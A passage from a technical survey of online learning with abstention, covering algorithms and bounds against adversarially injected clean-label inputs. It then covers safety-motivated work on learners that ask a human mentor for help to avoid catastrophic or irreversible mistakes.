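With β = T, the number of mistakes is of the same order as the best general guarantee for a stream with no injected inputs. According to Hanneke, a learner that always predicts and does not know the distribution can achieve an error rate of order d/n after n clean examples, which adds up to order d ln T mistakes over T rounds. So if the learner knows the clean distribution and can abstain, an adversary worsens the guarantee by at most a constant factor, however many inputs it injects.

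### What the learner has to know

The learner needs the true label after each mistake and ignores all other labels, so censored feedback is enough. Abstention-only feedback is insufficient because it would never reveal the learner's mistakes.

The proofs also need every label to be correct. With noisy labels, a single example can't rule out a hypothesis, so the learner has to decide when it has seen enough to discard one. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* handles this for thresholds with randomly flipped labels, using a version of the learner that abstains on disagreement. The noisy case remains open for general classes.

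Computing time is another obstacle. Blanchard and colleagues note that calculating the potential would typically take time exponential in d, and they leave open whether a fast algorithm exists. Goel and colleagues had earlier asked whether one exists for linear separators, even when the clean inputs follow a normal distribution.

The most demanding assumption is that the learner knows the clean distribution. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, describe this as a very strong form of access to the distribution, because the learner can get the exact value of any quantity that depends on it. Estimating those quantities in the obvious way would take a number of samples that grows like T raised to a multiple of d.

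Such numbers come from the potential, where the term β^d ρ_d with β = T still contributes 1 when ρ_d is as small as T^(−d). For d = 10 and a million rounds, that probability is 10^(−60), far too small to detect by drawing separate groups of ten inputs. With β = 100, it is 10^(−20), which is still far too small to measure this way.

Reusing samples might help, since n clean samples contain on the order of n^d groups of d. A hospital with a large archive of trusted ordinary cases might then be able to approximate the potential well enough. Edelman and Goel leave open whether a number of clean samples polynomial in T and d would be enough for a broad range of classes.

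## Mixed streams with an unknown clean distribution (2023 to 2026)

Most learners have no archive of inputs known to be clean. They have only the stream, which may contain any number of injected inputs that look just like clean ones. A learner that knows the clean distribution can keep its errors (mistakes plus abstentions on clean inputs) to order log T. Without that knowledge, errors must grow at least like √T, even for some classes of VC dimension 1. The first learner to achieve this rate for every class of finite VC dimension appeared in November 2026, and its guarantee covers only oblivious adversaries, which fix their injected inputs in advance.

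### Why the history is a misleading sample

The learner for a known distribution relies on ρ_k(V), the probability that the version space V shatters k new clean draws. The obvious way to estimate it is to hold out a group of k past examples and check whether the hypotheses that fit all the other labels still allow every labelling of the group. The estimate is the share of groups that pass. Goel and colleagues note that this estimate is unbiased if no one has injected any examples.

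Blanchard and colleagues show that an adversary can make this estimate too low by injecting duplicates. Suppose a learner of thresholds on [0,1] has seen 100 clean inputs. Only two of them would be uncertain if held out, the largest labelled + and the smallest labelled −, so the estimate of ρ₁ is 2%. The adversary then injects 9,900 copies of a smaller input labelled +. None of the copies is uncertain when held out, because the other copies determine its label. The estimate falls to 0.02%, although the gap between the largest + and the smallest − is as wide as before. A learner that relied on this estimate would wrongly conclude that it could abstain on everything in the gap and almost never abstain on a clean input.

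### Counting the evidence for a guess

The first algorithms for an unknown distribution do not estimate it. Goel and colleagues designed one for classes of VC dimension 1 and another for axis-aligned rectangles.

The possible locations of a lost file give an example of a class with VC dimension 1. Each input is a folder, and its label is + if the file is inside it or any of its subfolders. No two folders can take all four combinations of labels. If one contains the other, the inner folder cannot be + while the outer one is −. If neither contains the other, they cannot both be +. Thresholds correspond to folders that are all nested in one another, and singletons to folders that do not contain one another. Ben-David proved that every class of VC dimension 1 has this tree structure if + is redefined to mean "differs from a fixed reference hypothesis".

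When the learner is uncertain about a folder, it counts the earlier folders whose labels do not yet follow from the known +'s but would follow if this folder were + as well. It predicts − if there are at least s of them and abstains otherwise. For example, if the folders are side by side, it abstains on the first s new ones and then predicts − until it finds the file.

Each mistake settles at least s earlier folders, and each round adds at most one unsettled folder, so the learner makes at most T/s mistakes. To bound the clean abstentions, Goel and colleagues call a clean input attackable if some set of injected inputs could make the learner abstain on it, given all the other clean inputs. At most s of any n clean inputs are attackable. Every order of the clean inputs is equally likely, so the learner abstains on the n-th with probability at most s/n. Summing these probabilities bounds the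 expected number of clean abstentions by about s ln T. Setting s = √(T/ln T) bounds both kinds of error by about √(T ln T), or about 3,700 of each in a million rounds. The definition of attackable allows any injected inputs, so the bound also covers adaptive adversaries.

An early version of this algorithm predicted whichever label had the larger count. Heinzler's master's thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (April 2025), showed that this version could make mistakes on thresholds without settling anything. The current version of the 2023 paper corrects the rule.

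For rectangles in p coordinates, the learner predicts − until it sees its first +. It then tracks the smallest box containing every known +. When it is uncertain about an input outside the box, it counts the earlier inputs that have at least one coordinate between the box and the new input. It predicts − if there are at least s of them and abstains otherwise. After a mistake, the box grows to cover those coordinates. Each earlier input can therefore count toward at most p mistakes, so the learner makes at most pT/s + 1 mistakes.

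With the same s as before, the limits are about p√(T ln T) mistakes and twice as many clean abstentions. For two coordinates and a million rounds, that is about 7,400 mistakes and 14,900 clean abstentions. (The 2023 paper gives p√(T log T) in its introduction but √(pT log T) in its theorem. Heinzler's more detailed proof supports the larger figure.)

### A clean block that the learner cannot identify

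In February 2026, Edelman and Goel proved that no algorithm can avoid the √T dependence. Their adversary uses a class like the folders. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000.

Every folder has 1,000 subfolders, and the adversary hides the file 1,000 levels down, choosing the path at random. It divides the stream into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds each. The inputs in the first block are random subfolders of the top folder. Exactly one of the top folder's subfolders contains the file, and the inputs in the second block are random subfolders of that one. Later blocks continue down the path in the same way. The adversary then picks one block at random to be clean. The clean distribution is uniform over the 1,000 subfolders that block draws from, and the inputs in all the other blocks are injected.

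The stream looks the same whichever block is clean. An abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling in the clean block, where it counts as an error. If the learner predicts − on a new subfolder before the + has appeared, it is wrong with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Predicting + is no safer, so each of these inputs adds at least 1/1,000 to the expected number of errors. A block contains about 430 of them on average, so over 1,000 blocks the learner can expect at least about 430 errors. Finding the right subfolder in one block does not help in the next, because the learner still does not know where the file lies inside that subfolder.

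A learner that knew the clean distribution could recognize the clean block, because its subfolders appear nowhere else. It would abstain in every other block and predict − in the clean one until the + appeared. It would make at most one mistake and never abstain on a clean example.

Changing the number of subfolders shifts the balance between mistakes and clean abstentions. With b subfolders and blocks of b rounds, a guess is wrong with probability at least 1/b, while an abstention is in the clean block with probability b/T. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, also from February 2026, Yu and Blanchard used a related construction to show that, for any α from 0 to 1, an adversary can force either T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 clean abstentions on average. The 2023 algorithm for VC dimension 1 matches these bounds up to a logarithmic factor when s = T^(1−α).

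### Robust witnesses and half-planes

Edelman and Goel turned a principle shared by the 2023 algorithms into a general method. The learner scores every group of k past examples by how much the other examples leave undetermined about that group. It guesses on an uncertain input only if a wrong guess would lower the total score by at least a fixed amount τ.

This method works for a class if its examples provide robust witnesses. This means that any sufficiently large set of examples contains an example x and a group of k others such that giving x the wrong label lowers the group's score by at least 1 or contradicts the group's labels. The condition must hold whatever correctly labelled examples the adversary adds, including duplicates.

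Half-planes are the main new application. Each hypothesis labels the points on one side of a line +. If a past point B lies further toward the + side than another past point A, then any point reached from a known + by moving in the direction from A to B must also be +. The learner does not know how A and B compare, so it scores each pair by the number of outcomes (A further, B further or a tie) that the remaining hypotheses allow. Edelman and Goel prove that any large enough set of examples contains a point whose label follows from one such comparison and the labels of the other points. Giving that point the wrong label rules out the true outcome of the comparison, which lowers the pair's score.

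Each new example takes part in up to T pairs, so the total score can rise by order T² over the stream. Each mistake lowers the score by at least τ, so there can be at most order T²/τ mistakes. The bound on clean abstentions is order √τ log T. Setting τ to about T^(4/3) makes both bounds order T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000. An older kind of witness from active learning would compare more points at once and give the weaker bound of T^(4/5), or about 63,000.

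Edelman and Goel point out that an attacker can prevent a program that cannot abstain from learning half-planes reliably by adding correctly labelled training examples aimed at one test point. In the injection model, such an attack can spoil at most one clean input at a time, so the total damage stays small as long as the learner handles the injected inputs safely. The method does not extend directly to separators in three or more coordinates, where the older kind of witness does not exist.

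### AbstainBoost: trying every possible set of clean inputs

Yu and Blanchard's AbstainBoost was the first algorithm with a guarantee for every class with finite VC dimension. It builds on what a learner could do if it had past inputs it knew to be clean.

Such a learner could estimate shattering probabilities from the bank and then run a version of the 2023 algorithm for a known distribution. That algorithm's cutoffs for ending each level are far too small to measure, so Yu and Blanchard choose the level k again each round. Let ε be the fraction of clean inputs on which the learner is willing to abstain. The learner uses the highest level k for which each estimated probability up to ρ_k is more than ε times the one before it. A bank of order d²/ε inputs, times a logarithmic factor, is enough to measure these ratios. With a clean bank, this learner makes fewer than 5d² ln(1/ε) mistakes and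 at most 18εT clean abstentions on average.

The real learner does not know which rounds are clean, so AbstainBoost runs one "weak learner" for every possible labelling of every set of rounds that could form the bank. At least one of these weak learners has the right bank and labels.

An ordinary weighted vote is not enough to combine the weak learners' answers, because the result has to be close to the best weak learner in both mistakes and abstentions. AbstainBoost discards weak learners once they have made too many mistakes, and it ignores the first predictions of the rest. A weak learner that makes far more predictions than its permitted number of mistakes without being discarded must be right most of the time, so a majority vote of those still predicting is rarely wrong. When only a few weak learners predict, AbstainBoost passes the input to another vote meant for smaller groups. It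 abstains only if no predictions are left.

With L weak learners, this combination makes a number of mistakes proportional to (ln L)²/ε. Specifying a bank takes on the order of 1/ε choices, so ln L is of order 1/ε and the total number of mistakes is of order 1/ε³. For any α up to 1/3, AbstainBoost guarantees order T^(3α) mistakes and order d²T^(1−α)(log T)^(5/3) clean abstentions against an oblivious adversary.

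The constants are also large. With d = 1, ε = 1/100 and a million rounds, the proof requires a bank of about 30 million inputs, so the guarantee is useless for a stream of that length. The result was important because it showed that finite VC dimension is enough for both kinds of error to become a vanishing fraction of the rounds.

### The history potential

The November 2026 algorithm of Blanchard and colleagues returns to holding out past examples, but sums the results instead of averaging them. It doesn't use banks or weak learners.

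Call a group of past examples free if the hypotheses that fit all the labels outside the group still allow every labelling of the group. No free group has more than d members. The learner chooses a small number β and does the following on each round:

1. Give each past example the weight β(1 + aβ/d), where a is the number of rounds since it arrived.
2. Multiply the weights within each free group, and add up the results. The empty group counts as 1. The sum is the history potential.
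3. Compute what the potential would become if the new input were labelled +, and if it were labelled −.
4. If both values are more than three-quarters of the current potential, abstain. Otherwise predict the label with the larger value.
5. See the true label and add the example to the history.

The age weights in step 1 make a small improvement, but the argument is easier to follow if every example has weight β. The thresholds example then has a potential of 1 + 2β, because the largest + and the smallest − are each free on their own but not together. Adding 9,900 copies of a smaller + leaves this value unchanged, because the copies add no free groups and the potential is not an average that they could dilute.

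With singletons, for example, each of n different inputs labelled − is free on its own, so the potential is 1 + nβ. If the next new input were labelled +, it would determine all the earlier labels, and the potential would drop to 1 + β. With β = 1/1,000, this drop is too small to justify a guess until n reaches 335, so the learner abstains on the first 335 new inputs and then predicts −. With the age weights, it starts predicting after 293.

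**Mistakes.** Adding an example multiplies the potential by at most 1 + β. This is because every free group in the longer history is either an old free group or an old free group plus the new example. As with a known distribution, a mistake multiplies it by at most 3/4. The potential starts at 1 and never falls below 1, because the empty group is always free on a realizable stream. After M mistakes in T rounds, therefore,

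1 ≤ (3/4)^M · (1 + β)^(T−M).

Taking logarithms gives at most about 3.5βT mistakes. With β = 1/1,000, the potential must grow for at least 288 rounds to offset one mistake, so the learner makes at most 3,462 mistakes in a million rounds. When the distribution is known, the potential starts high and can only fall, so the learner makes at most order log T mistakes. When it is unknown, the potential can grow a little on every round, so the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T unless the learner makes β smaller for longer streams.

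### Replaying the clean inputs in another order

The bound on clean abstentions comes from imagining the same examples in a different order. With equal weights, the potential does not depend on the order of the history, so whether the learner abstains on an input depends only on which examples came before it.

An example in a history is bad if the learner would have abstained on it had it arrived last. Blanchard and colleagues show that at most about 2d/β examples are bad, however long the history is and whatever the adversary has added to it. If the learner would abstain on x, then both labels leave a large potential, which is possible only if the free groups that contain x make up a share of at least about β/2 of the total. Each free group has at most d members, so the shares of all the examples add up to at most d, which gives the bound.

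The adversary is oblivious, so it would have injected the same inputs if the clean ones had arrived in another order. Each of the first i clean inputs is equally likely to have arrived last, and the chance that the last one is bad is at most about 2d/(βi). For d = 10 and β = 1/1,000, at most 20,060 examples are bad, so the 100,000th clean input triggers an abstention with a probability of at most about 20%.

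Adding up these probabilities gives order (d/β) log T clean abstentions. The age weights remove the logarithm. Because old examples weigh more, an input that triggers an abstention would usually have had a much larger share of the potential had it arrived earlier. The shares still cannot add up to more than d, so late abstentions must be rarer. The chance of abstaining on the i-th clean input falls to order (d/(βi))² + d/i, which adds up to order d/β when β is small, but the limit on mistakes roughly doubles.

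The proof's only assumption about the clean inputs is that they arrive in random order, so it would still hold if an adversary chose those inputs, as long as the adversary did not control their order.

### The price of not knowing the distribution

Setting β = T^(α−1) gives order T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) clean abstentions for any 0 ≤ α < 1. The table compares this with AbstainBoost for a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on d.

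| Mistakes | Clean abstentions, AbstainBoost | Clean abstentions, history potential |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 316,228 | 31,623 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 31,623 | 31,623 | 32 |

No learner can improve on the last column by more than a constant factor. To show that the factor d is also necessary, Blanchard and colleagues extended the hidden-block construction to d separate folder trees, each with its own lost file. Each block mixes subfolders from all the trees. For any whole number A from 1 to T/32, there is a class of VC dimension d on which every learner either makes more than A clean abstentions on average or makes at least

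(1/1,024) · min(dT/A, T)

mistakes on average.

The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, but their values differ. When the learner balances the two kinds of error, both bounds on the total are of order √(dT). With d = 10 and a million rounds, the lower bound is only about 3 errors. The next table gives the guarantees for the same case, using equal weights because the paper gives explicit constants for them.

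| Clean distribution | β | Most mistakes | Clean abstentions, at most on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1,000,000 | 480 | 2 |
| Unknown | 0.001 | 3,462 | about 98,500 |
| Unknown | 0.0032 | about 10,900 | about 38,700 |
| Unknown | 0.01 | about 33,400 | about 14,800 |

The difference grows with the length of the stream. Over 100 million rounds, the 480 mistakes become about 640, while the 10,900 become about 110,000 if the learner again sets β to √(d/T). Both kinds of error still shrink toward zero as a fraction of the rounds.

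### When abstaining hides the label

The history potential uses the true label on every round, but with censored feedback, the learner sees no label when it abstains. If it stored only the labels it sees, the history would depend on its own decisions about when to predict, and the replay argument would fail.

Blanchard and colleagues' learner instead stores every input without its label. It uses labels only after mistakes, to remove hypotheses from the version space. The potential counts groups of past inputs that the version space still shatters. The version space can still depend on the order of the clean inputs, so the replay argument has to cover every version space that could arise. To limit how many there are, the learner resets its version space to H every (d/β) ln(T+1) rounds. With d = 10, β = 1/1,000 and a million rounds, it resets about every 138,000 rounds.

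Forgetting the removed hypotheses allows some extra mistakes, but the total is still at most about 14βT. The number of abstentions on clean examples is of order d/β + d(log T)³. For long streams, hiding these labels therefore worsens the guarantee by only a constant factor.

### Adversaries that react

An adaptive adversary can choose its injections after seeing earlier clean draws. For instance, it might inject points close to the first clean input. If a different clean input had come first, the adversary would have injected different points, so the clean inputs cannot be reordered within one fixed history. The bound on bad examples still holds for each history, but it no longer limits the chance that the latest clean input is bad.

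AbstainBoost has a similar difficulty even when a bank is clean, because the adversary can choose later inputs that lead to a version space for which the bank happens to give a poor estimate. Yu and Blanchard solve this for classes with a limited number of possible version spaces. H has l-reduction dimension D if, on any n ≥ D inputs, restricting H with up to l labelled examples in every possible way gives at most n^D different classes. A moderately large bank can then give accurate estimates for all these version spaces at once. To keep l small, each weak learner updates its version space only after a mistake.

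Linear separators in p coordinates have an l-reduction dimension of order p²l. For this class, AbstainBoost guarantees at most order T^(3α) mistakes and about p^4.67 · T^(1−α) clean abstentions. This extends the earlier result for half-planes to any number of coordinates.

Blanchard and colleagues improved the dependence on T by shortening each weak learner's description. Their version stores a short list of shattered groups from the bank, just long enough to approximate its estimates, so ln L, where L is the number of experts, no longer grows with 1/ε. They also replaced the layers of votes with a single set of weights. When the combined learner abstains, it raises the weight of every expert that predicted, and when it predicts, it halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. This reduces the number of mistakes added by combining the experts from order (ln L)²/ε to order (ln L)/ε.

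For a class with reduction dimension D (at l of order d log T), the resulting limits are of order

T^α + d²D(log T)⁴ mistakes and d²D · T^(1−α)(log T)⁴ clean abstentions.

The same guarantee holds with censored feedback. The growth with T now matches the oblivious case up to logarithmic factors, but these factors can be large. For linear separators, the extra term in the mistake bound is of order p⁵(log T)⁵. Even with two coordinates and natural logarithms, this is about 16 million when T is a million. That is more than the number of rounds, so the bound becomes informative only for much longer streams.

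Nobody has proved a similar result for every class with finite VC dimension d. As of November 2026, it was unknown whether a learner facing an adaptive adversary can always keep both kinds of error below a polynomial in d times T raised to a power less than 1. The known lower bounds use oblivious adversaries, so they do not show whether an adversary gains power by reacting to the stream. The 2023 results for VC dimension 1 and rectangles hold against adaptive adversaries because their proofs allow any injected inputs.

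### Noisy labels and computing time

All of these guarantees assume correct labels. A single flipped label could leave no hypothesis that fits the whole history. Then even the empty group would not be free, and the history potential, which must stay at 1 or above for the proof to hold, would drop to 0.

Heinzler extended the injection model to random labels. Each input has some probability of being labelled +, and the adversary can choose inputs but cannot change their labels. The thesis proves bounds on both kinds of error for its learner of thresholds with randomly flipped labels. Heinzler also considered guessing, as the noise-free algorithms do, on inputs where the plausible hypotheses disagree, but found obstacles and no general method.

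Computing time is a limitation even when the labels are correct. Blanchard and colleagues describe their algorithms as information-theoretic, meaning that they show what the available data allow but not a practical way to compute it. Calculating the history potential directly requires checking every group of up to d past examples, and a million examples contain about 500 billion pairs and 1.7 × 10^17 groups of three. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether a faster algorithm could work by repeatedly calling a standard routine that finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on a set of examples.

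## What the trade-offs imply for systems that must ask people sparingly (2016 to 2026)

An abstention helps only if someone else deals with the input, often a person with little time. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, lists eight research problems. The first is how a system can detect when its training data leave the right answer open, so that it asks its operators only then.

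A classic parable illustrates the problem. The US army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did suspiciously well. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to measure brightness. Brightness fitted the training data as well as the type of tank did. A better system would have asked for a label when it first saw an American tank in sunshine.

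KWIK does this if both rules are in the hypothesis class, because it abstains whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree. Taylor and colleagues liked that it does not require future inputs to resemble the training data, asks only a limited number of questions and, under its assumptions, makes no critical errors. A method that is right 95% of the time would not satisfy them, since it could make 50,000 errors in a million rounds. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk, also used this problem as its one detailed technical example and discussed KWIK as an approach to it.

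Efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few coordinates. Even for simple classes, avoiding every mistake can take far too many questions.

### Choosing a mistake budget from costs

Suppose that one mistake does as much harm as w queries. A learner with a budget of k mistakes and at most A abstentions then has a total cost of at most wk + A, measured in queries. The exact values for a million thresholds give these limits:

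| Mistake budget k | Most queries | Total cost if w = 100 | Total cost if w = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,412 | 1,512 | 2,412 |
| 2 | 179 | 379 | **2,179** |
| 3 | 67 | **367** | 3,067 |
| 4 | 38 | 438 | 4,038 |

For thresholds, the best budget is three mistakes if a mistake does as much harm as 100 queries (w = 100), and two if w = 1,000. Raising the budget by one mistake is worthwhile as long as it saves more than w queries. Allowing a first mistake saves 998,587 queries, a second saves 1,233, a third saves 112 and a fourth saves 29. A budget of two is therefore best for any w between 112 and 1,233, so a rough estimate of w is often good enough. A budget of zero is best only if w is more than 998,587.

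No class of a million hypotheses is harder than thresholds, so the cost limits for thresholds apply to all such classes. But the best mistake budget for a particular class can be very different. For unions of at most five singletons on a million inputs, only the fifth mistake saves many queries, so the best budget is five if w is below 200,000 and zero if it is above. Someone who raised the budget one mistake at a time, and stopped when an increase did not lower the cost, would never reach five.

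### When one mistake is too many

This calculation only works if some finite number of queries is as bad as a mistake. A self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards, so allowing it one such mistake is useless. If avoiding a mistake is worth any number of queries, the learner must be allowed none. The limit on queries is then 999,999 again, and for thresholds on [0,1] there is no finite limit.

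A low average error rate does not solve this either. If each round has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million rounds is about 63%.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) offer a way around the objection in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They allow the agent to make mistakes but arrange for each one to add very little risk. On each round, the agent sees an input and either takes an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. A mistake is an action that differs from the mentor's. The agent learns the mentor's choice only when it asks, as with abstention-only feedback.

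Each action has some probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the rounds. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own, which can be read as added risk. The aim is for the total added risk, not just the average per round, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, and for the share of rounds on which the agent asks to approach zero too.

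### Two assumptions that the agent needs

The first assumption limits how suddenly the danger can change between similar inputs. Let m(x) be the mentor's action on input x, and let μ(x, y) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that round by taking action y. Local generalization means that for some number λ,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ λ · (distance between x and x′).

If the agent copies what the mentor did on a similar input, the risk rises by at most λ times the distance between the two inputs. For example, the right treatment for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot.

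The second assumption is that the mentor's policy, the rule that gives their action on each input, belongs to a known class that is not too complex. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or else finite VC dimension with a limited adversary. The limited adversary chooses a probability distribution for each input, but cannot make any region more than a fixed number of times as likely as under a uniform draw.

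Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization alone is not enough. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections and toss a coin for each to decide which of two actions is safe there. The wrong action is most dangerous at the middle of a section and harmless at its edges, so the danger never changes suddenly. Asking in one section reveals nothing about which action is safe in the others.

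Suppose there are 2,000 sections, λ = 1, and the agent can ask the mentor 1,000 times in a million rounds. Each wrong action has at most a 1 in 4,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the agent has to guess in at least half of the sections and is wrong about half the time there, so it takes about 250,000 wrong actions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole stream is below one in a trillion, although the mentor would be safe throughout. In general, if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, the adversary can choose the number of sections so that catastrophe becomes almost certain on long streams.

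A simple class is not enough without local generalization, either. Suppose the mentor takes an unusual action in one of 100,000 equal sections of the input space and the usual action everywhere else, and any wrong action is fatal. Such policies are intervals, so their class has VC dimension 2. An agent with 1,000 queries has at most a 1% chance of finding the special section. If it takes the usual action wherever it has not queried, it will almost certainly be wrong when an input lands in the special section. If it tries the unusual action, it will almost certainly pick the wrong place. The learner for intervals in mixed streams handles this problem by guessing and accepting an occasional mistake, which is not an option here because any mistake is fatal.

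The answer to the objection therefore depends largely on local generalization, which rules out cases where an action that was safe on one input is fatal on a nearly identical one.

### Asking when an input is unfamiliar

The agent keeps a finite list of policies that approximates the mentor's class, with a weight for each policy. On each round, it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor and lower the weight of every policy that disagrees.
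2. Otherwise, pick a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. Find the nearest recorded input on which the mentor took that action. If it is more than a distance r away, ask the mentor and record the answer.
4. If it is within r, take the proposed action.

The weights limit how often the agent is wrong, and the distance check limits the harm from each mistake. If the action in step 4 is wrong, the mentor still took it on some input within r, so the mistake adds at most λr to the risk. The total added risk is therefore at most λr times the number of mistakes, which can approach zero even as mistakes accumulate, as long as r shrinks faster than their number grows.

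With a million rounds, one-coordinate inputs and a class of Littlestone dimension 1, the agent asks at random on about a tenth of the rounds and sets r to 0.0001. The bound on mistakes is about 3,000, so the total added risk is at most about 0.3λ, or 3 percentage points if λ is 0.1.

For inputs with p coordinates, the added risk is of order T^(−1/(2p+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4p+1)/(4p+2)), apart from logarithmic factors and the size of the input space. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) accepted slightly more risk in exchange for fewer queries, with rates of T^(−1/(2p+2)) for risk and T^((2p+1)/(2p+2)) for queries. The table shows both sets of rates for a million rounds, leaving out constants, logarithms, λ and the dimension of the class.

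| Coordinates p | Added risk, 2024 | Queries, 2024 | Added risk, 2025 | Queries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 31,623 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 251,189 | 0.10 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 719,686 | 0.53 | 533,670 |

With ten coordinates, the agent asks on more than half of the rounds and still has almost no useful guarantee, because it needs a recorded answer near almost every input it meets. The number of small regions to cover grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, p. A medical record or a camera image has far more than ten coordinates, so these rates would help only if a short description captured everything relevant to safety.

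In one dimension, Plaut and colleagues can handle thresholds on [0,1] even when the adversary picks every input exactly. The agent divides the interval into equal buckets, asks once in each bucket it encounters, and repeats that answer for later inputs there. After a set number of inputs in a bucket, the agent splits it in half and makes sure it has an answer for each half. With 10,000 starting buckets, a million rounds and a limit of 100 inputs per bucket, it asks at most 50,000 times and adds at most 0.04λ to the risk. An adversary that keeps playing midpoints can still cause mistakes, but they do less harm as the buckets shrink.

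### Actions that change what comes next

So far, the agent has aimed only to avoid catastrophe, and its performance has been compared with the mentor's on the same inputs. But a robot's actions also affect which situations it meets next. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two unfamiliar actions, where one leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without help, the agent cannot tell which is which, and it cannot undo the wrong choice.

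An agent in the bad state has no good actions left, so comparing it with the best action available there would make it look successful. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. If the mentor reaches the good state and the agent reaches the bad one, the agent's regret is T − 1.

They apply local generalization to the consequences of actions. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a nearby situation, the probabilities of what happens next differ only slightly from those under the right action. The total chance that the agent ever departs from the mentor's course is therefore small. A departure loses at most about one unit of reward per remaining round, so the regret is at most about T times the added risk in the catastrophe model.

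For p coordinates, both the regret and the number of queries are of order T^((2p+1)/(2p+2)). Over a million rounds with one coordinate, that is about 31,600 of each, ignoring the factors omitted from the table. Rewards per round therefore approach the mentor's, and the agent asks less and less often, even though some actions are irreversible. Plaut and colleagues keep regret and queries separate because they see no clear way to choose a weight for combining them. The cost calculation above needs such a weight, w.

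### When there is nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) removes the mentor. The system already has a policy for its task and decides on each input whether to follow that policy or abstain. Abstaining gives a reward of 0, and the system learns nothing from it. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit.

The policy works well on one fully familiar input, and the distance from that input measures how unfamiliar a new one is. The average reward for following the policy changes by at most λ per unit of distance. The inputs are drawn independently from one distribution.

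Many standard algorithms for choosing between options start by trying each option once. Liaw and Plaut show that in this setting, following the policy on even the first input can have an infinite expected loss. This happens when the reward falls steadily with distance and very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite.

However, even a cautious system cannot guarantee that its regret grows more slowly than T if every input is at distance T. The policy might earn 1 on every round or lose λT − 1 on every round, and the system can find out which only by trying it. One trial could lose about as much as succeeding on every round would earn, while a system that never tries could miss a total reward of T.

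Their algorithm abstains on every input more than ln T away from the familiar one. It divides the remaining region into small cubes and follows the policy in each cube until the observed rewards show that doing so is harmful there. From then on, it always abstains in that cube. Its regret is of order

T^((p+1)/(p+2)) · (ln T)^(p+1) + T · (probability that an input is more than ln T away).

For any fixed distribution, the average regret per round approaches zero, but the bound is loose on streams of ordinary length. With one coordinate and a million rounds, its first term is about 1.9 million, ignoring constants, whereas a system that always abstains has a regret of at most one million. The first term, again ignoring constants, drops below the number of rounds only after about 24 million rounds.

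The algorithm also learns by taking losses. A trial near the edge of the trusted region can lose about λ ln T, which is 13.8λ when T is a million rounds. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a long enough stream can make up for any loss in their model, so their result deals with very large losses but does not answer the objection about irreversible ones.

### Operators, hypotheses and computing time

For the finite-class algorithms, one wrong answer from an operator can remove the target from the version space. The remaining hypotheses may then agree on a wrong label, which the learner will give without asking. The agent of Plaut and colleagues can work with an imperfect mentor, but the mentor must be consistent and follow a policy in the known class. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe in 5% of runs, the agent's risk is only guaranteed to be at most 5% plus the risk the agent adds. Plaut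 and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

Someone must also be available to answer whenever the system asks. The bounds limit the total number of queries but not their timing, so all 179 queries for a budget of two mistakes could come in the first 179 rounds. If 1,000 copies of a system learned separately, they could need 179,000 answers in total. In the catastrophe model, the agent must have the mentor's answer before it acts, which may be impossible in a moving car.

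In the tank example, a learner asks for help only if its hypothesis class contains both the rule about tanks and the rule about brightness. If the class contains only the brightness rule, every hypothesis agrees, and the learner gives wrong answers without asking for help. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system to detect when none of its hypotheses fits the world. A version of KWIK already allowed for this, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of coordinates, even for linear rules.

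The distance check in the catastrophe model does not depend on the class, so it still catches inputs that are far from anything recorded. But the agent has to measure similarity correctly. If the danger of a spot on an X-ray jumps at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone will rate a safe spot just under 3 mm and a dangerous one just over it as nearly the same. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

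Computing time can be prohibitive because the agent has to update the weight of every policy on its list, and the list can be enormous. For a class of VC dimension d and a million rounds of one-coordinate inputs, the bound on the list's length is 410,000^d. That is manageable for d = 1, but for d = 10 it is about 10^56. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a faster algorithm exists, and the 2025 paper describes its method as not ready for practical use.

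### How often language models guess

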